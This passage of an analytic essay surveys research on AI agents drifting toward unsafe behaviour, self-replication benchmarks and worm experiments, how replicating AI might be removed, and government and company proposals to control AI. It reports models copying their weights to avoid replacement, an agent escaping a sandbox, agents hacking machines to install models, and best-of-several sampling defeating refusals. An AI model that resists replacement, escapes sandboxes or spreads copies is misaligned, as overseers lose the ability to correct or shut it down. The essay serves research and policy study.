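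Simple arithmetic accounts for most of that fall. If each of three attempts has a 36.3% chance of refusing, independently of the others, all three will refuse only 4.8% of the time. Always choosing an answer over a refusal would therefore produce nearly the observed result. Real attempts at the same request are unlikely to be fully independent, but the calculation shows how choosing among several attempts, an ordinary way to improve performance, can undo a safeguard.

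Their tests of tools are weaker evidence of drift, because they mainly measure poor judgement about security. Across eight models, agents that made a tool for one job and could reuse it in a riskier one acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. When the researchers hid malicious code in popular software projects, even the most careful of six models rejected only 7.3% of the projects.

The researchers tried to repair some of this damage, with partial success:

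| What changed | Fix | Harmful requests or code refused, before and after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Tell the agent to treat memories as references, not rules | 54.4% to 66.9% |
| Workflow | Tell the picking step to consider safety | 5.6% to 13.1% |
| Outside tools | Tell the agent to refuse unsafe projects | 7.3% to 69.0% |

After the first two fixes, the agents still refused far less often than they had originally, and the third fix still let through nearly one in three malicious projects. Extra safety training for a self-trained model raised its rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%.

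Shao and colleagues could detect the drift in memory and workflow because the agents had been improving on one benchmark and the researchers checked them on another, RedCode-Gen, which played no part in deciding which strategies or workflows to keep. If developers began selecting agents by their RedCode-Gen scores, they would need a different test to find out whether the agents had become safer or only better at RedCode-Gen.

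## Whether AI can already spread outside human control, and whether it could be removed

A developer who finds that an agent has drifted can restore an earlier version if the agent runs on machines the developer controls. Warnings about runaway AI concern copies on other people's machines, and they often treat four claims as one: that a model can copy itself when told to, that it would do so unprompted, that the copies would survive attempts to remove them, and that the surviving copies would evolve. Researchers have tested the first claim many times since early 2025, and success rates have risen quickly. There is much less evidence for the other three.

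### Copying on instruction

In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *RepliBench*, a broad set of tests that divides replication into four abilities: obtaining a model's weights, installing them on new machines, getting the money or computing power to run them, and keeping that access without people regaining control. The best of seven models scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and on the hardest versions of 9 groups. The scoring was generous because a model got ten attempts at each task and needed only one success. A model that succeeds on 7% of single attempts would pass about half the time.

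The models were good at renting servers. They failed completely at an identity check like those banks require, and they struggled to set up copies that kept running or to get past realistic security protecting a model's weights. Some claimed to have finished tasks they had never started, and others noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to go on, so a low score didn't always mean they lacked the ability. Black, Stickland and colleagues, who built the tests, concluded that the models of the time posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

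The tests covered each part of replication separately, and a model that can do each part may still fail to replicate. If replication took four independent steps and a model managed each one half the time, it would complete all four about 6% of the time.

Other studies tested complete copying, but with easier tasks. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* reports success rates of up to 70%, and 30% for a model small enough to run on a mid-range PC. The agents in those tests already had access to the machine they copied themselves to. Eight leading models completed 26 of the 40 model-task combinations attempted in *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark that counts copying within one machine as well as to a neighbouring one.

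Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, reported a harder test in May 2026. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) required each agent to break into a second machine and leave a working model there, along with the software and prompt it needed to act as an agent. They counted a run as a success if the new copy answered queries.

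| Model | Released | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 of 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37 of 43 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 36 of 40 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 47 of 50 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 85 of 127 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 36 of 82 | 12 | 33% |

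The success rates exclude runs where the model refused. This matters most for GPT-5.4, which refused 46 times. Its rate drops to 15% if those runs count as failures.

Only the open-weight models in the study copied their own weights. Agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models have no access to their weights, which stay on the companies' servers, so the researchers had them install an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B, instead. The best of the models that copied themselves, Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded in 16 of 48 runs, the same 33% success rate as GPT-5.4, and it needs only one data-centre chip.

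The researchers gave the agents a lot of help. They instructed the agents to replicate, told them which machine to attack, planted one easy flaw in each target, and left out the defences a real company would have. They also stored login details where real websites rarely keep them. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, described such test environments as "like soft jelly in many cases", according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*.

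O'Reilly's objection applies to the break-in, but the models improved at the steps that follow it. Claude Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but produced only two working copies, while Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of 36 and produced 29. Over those nine months, the models got better at moving a very large model onto an unfamiliar machine and getting it running. The study doesn't show how often either model could break into a well-defended server, but once an agent is inside, by whatever route, those later steps are no longer much of an obstacle.

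The open-weight copies could sometimes copy themselves again. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of runs at the second machine in a chain and 6% at the third, again excluding refusals. In a separate demonstration, after a single initial instruction, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a computer in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, at which point the researchers stopped it.

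While these rates rose, both companies gave replication less weight in their safety policies. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic has dropped it from the list of abilities that trigger its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, and that OpenAI no longer makes releases depend on it.

### A worm on a network of 33 machines

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next without anyone's help. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes one that uses an open-weight language model to decide what to do at each machine. The researchers released it on an isolated network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices, and did not intervene for a week. Over 15 such runs, it copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or 62% of the network, and in some runs it reached a seventh generation.

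These machines were also easy to break into, because the researchers had given each one a common security flaw. They had written elaborate software to make up for what a small model doesn't know, but they deliberately left out anything that would help the worm hide. The worm also exploited three flaws that became public only after its model had finished training, because it could read the published warnings about them. An older worm would have needed a programmer to add code for exploiting each one.

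### Anthropic's experiments on small devices

Palisade's agents needed targets with data-centre chips and room for a model of up to 119 gigabytes. Few servers on the open internet qualify, and Air and colleagues think finding them is probably the main obstacle to replication in the wild. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) looked at household devices instead. They ran several experiments at Anthropic, but no single experiment shows a small model spreading across real devices.

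One experiment tested whether everyday hardware is good enough to run an AI model. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes how researchers bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each and set them up themselves to run Gemma 4, a Google model with 26 billion parameters. They split the model across all 15 because no single box had enough memory. The boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, according to *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026), so writing a 1,000-token plan would take about 43 minutes.

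Another experiment tested whether a small model could get a language model running on unfamiliar hardware. A model with nine billion parameters succeeded on 8 of 9 hardware types. In a related test, each generation left notes for the next. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事*, a Chinese news account of the research, reports that success rose from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in later ones. Letting the small model ask a much stronger one for advice made no difference, because it couldn't come up with useful questions.

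The notes are somewhat relevant to the claim that copies would evolve, because they are a change that later copies inherit. But better notes didn't lead to more copies in this test, so there was no selection, and Hintze's replicators are still the better evidence on that claim.

The last experiment covered the whole process. Models of up to 30 billion parameters failed it. They could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to do them in sequence. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight devices on a test network in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. The devices were cloud computers imitating Android gadgets. Like Palisade's closed models, GLM-5.2 spread a model weaker than itself, in this case one with eight billion parameters.

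Zhou and Freeman also simplified the test by removing some security steps, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, complained that the testing software launched the agents, that the agents had instructions to spread, and that the target machines didn't ask for a password. He wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still didn't demonstrate its headline claim. Zhou and Freeman concede most of this. They call the results an upper bound and, in a passage Saxton quotes, write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

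They forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and that small replicators may be possible soon after. But the test's targets were unprotected. Outside the test, a model would still have to find gadgets that strangers had left unprotected, and then run at the speed those gadgets allow. A model that fits on one cheap device is also far less capable than one that needs 15. Saxton put a model with one billion parameters on the small computer that runs the lights at home and gave it a list of three devices it could control. It tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and didn't exist.

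Many devices are unprotected, though. Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices, mostly cheap TV boxes and routers, had more than two million at its peak. The Anthropic researchers estimate that that many boxes could run about 133,000 copies of the larger model at once, with a combined output equal to that of about 40 H100 chips. That is two and a half times what the proposed ban on superintelligence would let anyone keep unmonitored, but it is tiny compared with a data centre.

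### Copying without instructions

Every agent in these tests was following instructions, but Air and colleagues list earlier studies in which models tried to copy themselves without being directly told to. In one study, more than half of the models did so when they were under pressure to keep a service running and had access to a group of servers. In another, models sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere after learning that the operators planned to replace them. Claude 3 Opus copied out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials after training on documents that implied its developers would make it comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5% of trials without those documents.

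In all of these cases, the experimenters had set up a situation in which copying served some purpose. AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations, even though the replication ability it measured rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. This is some evidence against the RepliBench announcement's suggestion that lack of ability may be holding models back more than lack of motive, since attempts should then have become more common as ability grew. Attempts may still become more common, because developers are training agents to pursue longer tasks, and an agent that is still running has a better chance of finishing one.

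In 2026 some agents under test reached systems outside their test environments. An agent can do this without replicating, and the escape that Air and colleagues discuss did not involve copying weights.

Whether an AI has its own motive to spread may matter less than it seems, because a criminal can instruct it to, and the smaller open-weight models that copied themselves in Palisade's study run on a chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, AI consultant Jeff Watkins similarly expects the near-term danger to come from attackers who use agents to speed up familiar crimes. He doubts that a leading model could spread by itself, given the hardware it needs.

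### The record of computer worms

None of these experiments tested whether the copies could survive people trying to remove them. Guan and colleagues' worm ran for a week on a network with no defenders, and Palisade's researchers ended their own chain. The best evidence about removal comes from ordinary worms and viruses, and Boudry expects defenders to keep up with feral AI because of that same evidence.

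In 2017, the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service, even though a patch for the flaw it used had been available for months. Guan and colleagues credit patching with interrupting the spread of such worms. WannaCry also had an off switch, apparently by accident. Before running, each copy tried to reach an unregistered web address. A security researcher registered the address on the first day, and new copies that could reach it then stopped without spreading.

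Conficker, a worm that attacked Windows computers from November 2008, took much longer to clean up. Microsoft had patched the flaw it exploited a month earlier, but by January 2009 estimates of infected computers ranged from about 9 million to 15 million. A coalition of technology companies blocked the web addresses its makers could have used to send it instructions. That made it far less dangerous, but Microsoft still detected it on 1.7 million computers in the last three months of 2011.

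Boudry is right that defenders can contain a worm, but containing it is far from removing it. Conficker survived for years on machines whose owners never installed a free fix, even though its copies couldn't learn.

### Whether AI replicators would be harder to remove

Zhou and Freeman expect worse from AI because it would have no central point to shut off and could figure out unfamiliar devices by itself. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, has gone further and warned that soon nobody may be able to shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers.

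I find the missing off switch the less persuasive of the two reasons. A company can cut off an agent that calls its model over the internet. An agent that carries its own weights has no off switch, but most worms don't either unless somebody builds one in. In Guan and colleagues' worm, copies on small devices relied on infected machines with better chips to run the model, so defenders who found those machines first could have disabled many copies at once.

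Guan and colleagues' worm differs from a conventional one mainly in its ability to adapt. A conventional worm carries a fixed list of flaws and can't spread once people have patched them all. Guan and colleagues' worm correctly identified an average of 31 flaws across its network, so a patch for any one of them would have closed only one route. It could also add new flaws to its list. WannaCry struck months after the patch came out, and a worm that used new flaws within days of their publication would reach many organisations before they had installed the fix. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm to find and patch flaws, but defenders, unlike attackers, would need the owner's cooperation.

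The size of AI replicators is also a large handicap. A 119-gigabyte file takes time to move and is hard to miss on a monitored network, and even a small model takes up several gigabytes. This is partly why Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to need days to double in number. If it doubled every three days, it would grow from one device to two million in about nine weeks.

Whether people could remove it in that time depends on how quickly they find copies. If the number of copies doubles every d days when nobody interferes, and defenders remove half of any group of copies within h days, the number after t days is

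$$N(t)=N_0\,2^{\,t/d\,-\,t/h}$$

The population shrinks only if the time defenders need to remove half the copies (h) is shorter than the time the copies take to double without removals (d). Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. If d is 3 days and h is 10, the population would still double about every 4.3 days. If defenders could cut h to 2 days, it would halve every six days, and a million copies would be nearly gone in four months.

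Securing devices also helps, by slowing the spread. If owners or manufacturers fixed half of the vulnerable devices, each copy would take roughly twice as long to find its next host, so d would rise from 3 to 6. Defenders who needed five days to remove half of the copies could then shrink a population that would otherwise have kept growing. However, the formula assumes that all copies are equally easy to find. A variant that took 10 days to find would keep multiplying while the rest died out. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn about this selection for evasion.

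Palisade's agents, which need powerful servers, took 30 to 60 minutes to make each copy, far less than any detection time. But they would soon run out of suitable machines. Those machines are also expensive, so their owners have reason to notice that somebody else is using them.

On household devices, by contrast, growth would be slow, but hardly anyone would be looking. The 10-day figure comes from organisations, many of which pay people to watch their networks, while the owner of a hijacked TV box may notice only that films stutter. An internet provider could see the box sending out gigabytes of data and cut it off. But somebody would have to update the box's software to stop the next copy from infecting it, and the makers of the cheapest boxes rarely issue updates.

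## Whether any authority has the means to steer

A government could order the makers of cheap TV boxes to keep updating them, which would slow the spread of AI replicators without anyone having to find the copies. It could also act earlier, on the chips that run AI, the training of models, the release of their weights, the cloud accounts that agents use, or the agents themselves. An authority needs different information at each point, and at each there is something it can't control.

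| Where it acts | What it can stop or redirect | What it has to know | What lies beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Training large models, or running huge numbers of copies | Where the chips are and who uses them | Household devices and small clusters |
| Training runs | Which large models exist and what developers reward | The size, methods and test results of each run | Hidden runs, and changes to prompts, memory and tools |
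| Release of weights | Whether strangers can copy and alter a model | What the model could do after fine-tuning | Models already released, stolen or released abroad |
| Cloud accounts | Agents renting servers | Who pays and who answers for the agent | Private machines, hijacked devices and human accomplices |
| Deployed agents | What a particular agent does, copies or changes | Logs of its actions and modifications | Agents whose owners don't cooperate |

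### Why open weights weaken control through data centres

The proposed ban on superintelligence relies heavily on counting chips, but it would let anyone keep 16 Nvidia H100s unmonitored. Those chips could run about 16 copies, one per chip, of Qwen3.6-27B, the open-weight model that copied itself in Palisade's tests.

The underlying problem is that altering a model takes far less computing than making one. A common approximation for the number of operations in training is

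$$C\approx 6ND$$

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens of text. Suppose a company trains a model with 27 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens. That takes about 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations, which would keep one H100 busy for roughly 150 years at 10¹⁵ operations a second. Fine-tuning the finished model on another 10 million tokens would take the same chip about 27 minutes. Inspectors have a good chance of finding the data centre that did the original training and almost no chance of noticing the fine-tuning. Copying the file takes no training at all.

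Control over data centres still limits how many new models appear for people to copy. It also limits how many copies can run at once, since running a million copies at one per chip would take a million expensive chips. This second limit is weaker for small models, which can run on hardware that nobody monitors, though only slowly on household devices.

The number of operations used in training is also becoming a poorer guide to which models are dangerous. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that many laws assume companies improve AI by scaling up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Companies were already turning to other methods, such as letting models reason for longer before they answer. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models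 released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Aguirre's proposed cap of 10²⁷ would have allowed all of those models.

An authority with access to a training run could measure its size and also require developers to keep selecting for a habit such as accepting shutdown. Hintze's results suggest that such a habit may fade if nobody selects for it. To check compliance, the authority would need to see the developers' training rewards and test results, which companies usually keep secret.

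Releasing a model's weights is the last decision that applies to every copy. Before release, a company can withdraw the model from all its users, but afterwards it can only stop offering the download. Testers therefore have to consider how strangers might modify the model, and they can try only a few of the possible changes.

Cloud companies can check who is paying for a server without understanding the agent that uses it. Strict identity checks would have stopped the models in AISI's 2025 tests. Newer models may do better, and a person could always open the account for the agent, though the police could then question that person.

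The company that hosts a running agent's model can cut the agent off, but this wouldn't necessarily remove its descendants. In Palisade's tests, agents running on closed models installed open-weight models, which would have kept running after the agents were cut off.

### What the US government did in June 2026

The United States showed in June 2026 how quickly a government can shut off a closed model. President Trump had just signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that the order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing.

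On 12 June the Commerce Department barred non-US nationals from two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, that had raised security concerns. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban covered foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders in partner countries. A day later Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, which *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?* says was seemingly the only way to comply.

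On 26 June the department let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 because it had decided that "appropriate safeguards" were in place, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. It lifted the remaining restrictions four days later.

This was the first use of export controls to control access to an AI model, according to Lawfare, a site about law and national security. Earlier export controls on AI had dealt almost entirely with chips. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had stretched laws about transferring technology to cover using it. A Biden-era rule would have put model weights on the export-control list, but the department rescinded it in May 2025, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog. Even that rule exempted open-weight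 models.

This episode is strong evidence that a government can stop a model when one company hosts every copy. But the department restricted who could use the models and didn't change how anyone trained, copied or modified them, so the episode is weak evidence that a government can steer AI.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the action effectively turned the voluntary framework into a licensing system. A Lawfare analysis in October reached the same conclusion and added that OpenAI had limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Companies have good reason to agree to such requests after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

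In September, though, the administration took a much gentler approach. Trump and six AI companies signed what Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

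### What European and Californian law covers

Recital 110 of the European Union's AI Act lists models "making copies of themselves" or training other models among the risks of the most capable general-purpose AI. A recital explains a law without creating duties, but Article 55 requires developers of such models to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in this class.

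The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act lists self-replication and self-improvement among the possible sources of loss of control, a risk that companies must assess if they sign. The European Commission can order developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine developers that refuse. Recalling an open-weight model could end its official distribution, but it couldn't retrieve copies from private computers.

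The European rules are weakest on what happens to a model after its release. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on its developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The 27-minute fine-tuning in the example above used about one three-millionth. If a thousand people each made such a change in turn, they would together use only 0.03%. The guidelines sensibly spare hobbyists paperwork, but they leave nobody responsible for a lineage that changes in many small steps.

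California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. It applies to developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and the law counts a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" as one source of such risk. A risk is catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

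Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury, so an agent that copied itself to a rented server and hurt nobody would not count on that ground. It might still count if it deceived its developer to do so, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law doesn't forbid self-copying or give the state the power to block releases. If Kaplan's figures include every stage of training, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below the law's threshold.

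### What governments and companies propose

In November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain would seek to agree during its 2027 G20 presidency. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check the developers' work, and AI should serve the public and be kept from bad actors.

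Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, but his announcement doesn't mention replication. The guardrails could cover replication, depending on the standards that the AI Security Institute has promised to draft before the next G20 meeting. An agreement that people must be able to intervene doesn't give them a reliable way to do it, and the institute itself has said that current safety methods have "significant limitations", as The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

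In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development before deciding whether to do so. For a pause to work, well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to be able to verify that the others had stopped. They would also need to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

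Verification is the hardest part, because training runs use general-purpose equipment and are much easier to hide than missile silos. A company that secretly kept training during a pause could take the lead. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that countries can develop ways to check on each other, but says such systems took decades to build. It expects it would slow down or pause if its competitors verifiably did the same.

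This is a good argument for preparing early, since a government can't slow or stop AI development with tools that nobody has built. But the essay is about self-improvement and the training of successors. A government could verify that laboratories had stopped training without learning anything about copies of existing models on other people's machines.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), calling for independent evaluators inside each leading company, common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress among democracies, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. He also worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked machines. His plan might prevent a company from building such agents, but it would be much less useful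 against agents already running on other people's computers.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry set its own pace, noting that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow while preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei's proposals deserve to be judged on their merits, but Karpf's objection is a strong reason for someone outside the industry to write and enforce the rules.

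Amodei asked for legislation in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that stopping AI is neither feasible nor desirable, and proposes five principles for a US law. The most relevant is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, Anthropic has begun waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The company has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

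A fixed wait matters more as self-improvement gets faster. If each model needs T days of work to produce its successor and the wait is w days, the number of generations per year is

$$\frac{365}{T+w}$$

| Work per generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 5 days | 73 | 19 | 3.8 |

At roughly today's pace, Anthropic's own wait would change little. If AI could build its successor in five days, the same wait would cut the number of generations by nearly three quarters, and a 90-day wait would cut it by about 95%. Applying the rule would not require predicting what the new models could do. However, the formula overstates the reduction if older models keep working on the successor during the wait. The rule also depends on what counts as a new model. The Darwin Gödel Machine never changed its model, so none of its 80 rounds would have triggered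 a wait.

OpenAI prefers to limit capability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of $p_i$ at each of N positions, its perplexity is

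$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

OpenAI wants the first limit on AI intelligence to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, observed that the proposal doesn't specify where that limit should be, who would check or what would happen to a company that broke it.

Kaplan replied four days later with Anthropic's own scores and an offer to work on shared measures. He agreed that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but thought perplexity was a poor basis for a limit. He argued that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve problems. He also argued that companies could game the measure, and that limiting it would encourage them to put more effort into reinforcement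 learning.

An even bigger weakness is that perplexity can stay the same when agents improve or copy themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine made its agents better at fixing bugs without changing their model's perplexity, and a million copies of a model have the same perplexity as one. OpenAI's limit might slow the arrival of more capable models, but a regulator would need other measurements to track copying or changes to prompts, memory and tools. Rana and Singh's conditions for releasing agents, which forbid unsupervised self-deployment, remain more specific about copying and these changes than any of the newer proposals.

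### How companies' safety policies treat replication

The leading companies used to give replication more prominence. The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, set a threshold for models that could acquire resources and use them to run extra copies of themselves on rented hardware. The February 2025 version dropped it and instead had thresholds for automating AI research and for reasoning well enough to undermine human control.

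In October 2024, Anthropic similarly replaced its threshold for autonomous replication with a checkpoint for general autonomy. Reaching the checkpoint would prompt further evaluation but would not automatically require stricter safeguards. Anthropic also added thresholds for automated AI research. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework made self-improvement one of the risks that can delay a release, but moved "autonomous replication and adaptation" to a list of research subjects. Air and colleagues still described both companies' policies in much the same way in May 2026.

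The change is defensible, because a company that keeps its weights secure can shut off its own agents, whereas self-improvement could make all its other safeguards inadequate. Replication may also do most of its harm through hacking, which the companies assess separately. But they made the change before success rates in Palisade's test rose so quickly. The Claude and GPT agents in that test were also spreading another developer's model, so securing the Claude and GPT weights would not have stopped them.

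Restoring a replication threshold would help most if companies also tested whether an agent can install any capable model on a stranger's server. An agent that can do this can start a lineage even if it never accesses its own weights. Even then, a company's policy binds only that company, which can rewrite it.

### The case against central steering

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners fail because the knowledge they need is scattered among millions of people. Much of it concerns particular places and moments, and it goes out of date before anyone can collect it. The same is true of knowledge about AI agents. An accountant may know that an AI office assistant has started skipping a check, and a hobbyist may know why one version of a model is popular, while a regulator may know neither. Having many independent breeders, which Boudry regards as a safeguard, also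 scatters the information an authority would need.

Outsiders struggle to find out what is happening even inside one company. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, had unusually good access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. Researchers at both organisations were also unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence, which could plausibly be read in several ways. A law forcing Anthropic to hand over everything would not have removed that uncertainty.

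Better measurements could help a regulator tell whether self-improvement is speeding up at a company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee agents' actions and how companies divide their computing power. These measurements wouldn't show what happens to open-weight models after outsiders alter them.

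AI may also change faster than the rules. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that the length of tasks AI can reliably complete was doubling about every four months. If that continued, AI could reliably complete tasks 64 times as long after two years. A law that took that long to pass might be largely irrelevant to the systems in use by then.

Executive action is faster, but it has fewer protections against abuse. The Commerce Department needed no new law to restrict Anthropic's models. R Street, a free-market think tank, complained that the department had followed even less process than the voluntary framework required. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to loosen contract terms that barred their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon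 then labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

Just Security, another site about law and national security, wrote that it wasn't clear why the Commerce Department had singled out Anthropic, and reported speculation that the decision was connected to that dispute. The danger doesn't depend on the speculation being true. If a government can shut down a company's main products on security grounds that outsiders can't examine, those outsiders can't easily tell a legitimate use of that power from a vindictive one. An authority able to steer AI could also use that ability to promote surveillance as well as honesty.

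### Limits that don't require foresight

Hayek's argument is much stronger against detailed direction than against general rules. He favoured rules that governments announce in advance and apply to everyone, because people can use their own knowledge to decide how to comply. Such rules could include requiring a named person to be responsible for every rented server, a waiting period between generations of AI, and Ulrich's limit on how fast software may replicate. To enforce them, an authority has to detect violations, but it doesn't have to predict what an agent's hundredth descendant will be like.

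Writing even a simple rule takes some local knowledge. Many companies use software that automatically starts extra copies of a service when demand rises and removes them when it falls. A ban on all unattended copying would forbid this harmless practice. A better rule might let the operator set a maximum number of copies in advance and require a new decision to exceed it. The regulator would only have to check that a maximum existed and that the software couldn't raise it.

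An authority can also share the work. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed fisheries, forests and irrigation systems for generations. Where the resource was part of a larger system, the arrangements that lasted tended to have several layers, with local users making and monitoring many of the rules and larger bodies handling what those users couldn't. For AI, cloud companies could verify customers, developers could keep records of each variant, and a national regulator could audit both. An international body might only have to set minimum standards.

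Amodei's plan has layers of this kind, and he points out that some banks already have regulators working alongside their staff. Anthropic intends to invite evaluators from several organisations, which makes it harder for one friendly evaluator to hide a problem, but the arrangement still depends on the company's consent. A law could require companies to show a regulator the full evidence while letting them keep trade secrets out of published reports.

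The arrangement of these authorities matters as much as their number. Suppose three authorities each independently stop 90% of agents' attempts to spread. If an agent has to get past all three, it succeeds 0.1% of the time. If the three are cloud regulators in different countries and an agent can try each country in turn, it succeeds about 27% of the time. Sharing authority therefore works well when an agent must pass every check, but badly when it can look for the weakest one. Common minimum standards reduce this problem, as long as countries don't all rely on the same test.

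OpenAI similarly argues that cautious companies would fall behind without shared rules. It says that in September, after an agent escaped a sandbox, it paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". A common rule would spread that burden among the competitors it could reach.

Most layers of control are missing for an open-weight model on a private computer. There may be no developer in contact with it, no cloud account and no evaluator. The owner can delete the model, an internet provider can cut off a machine that is attacking others, and the police can investigate once somebody reports the harm.
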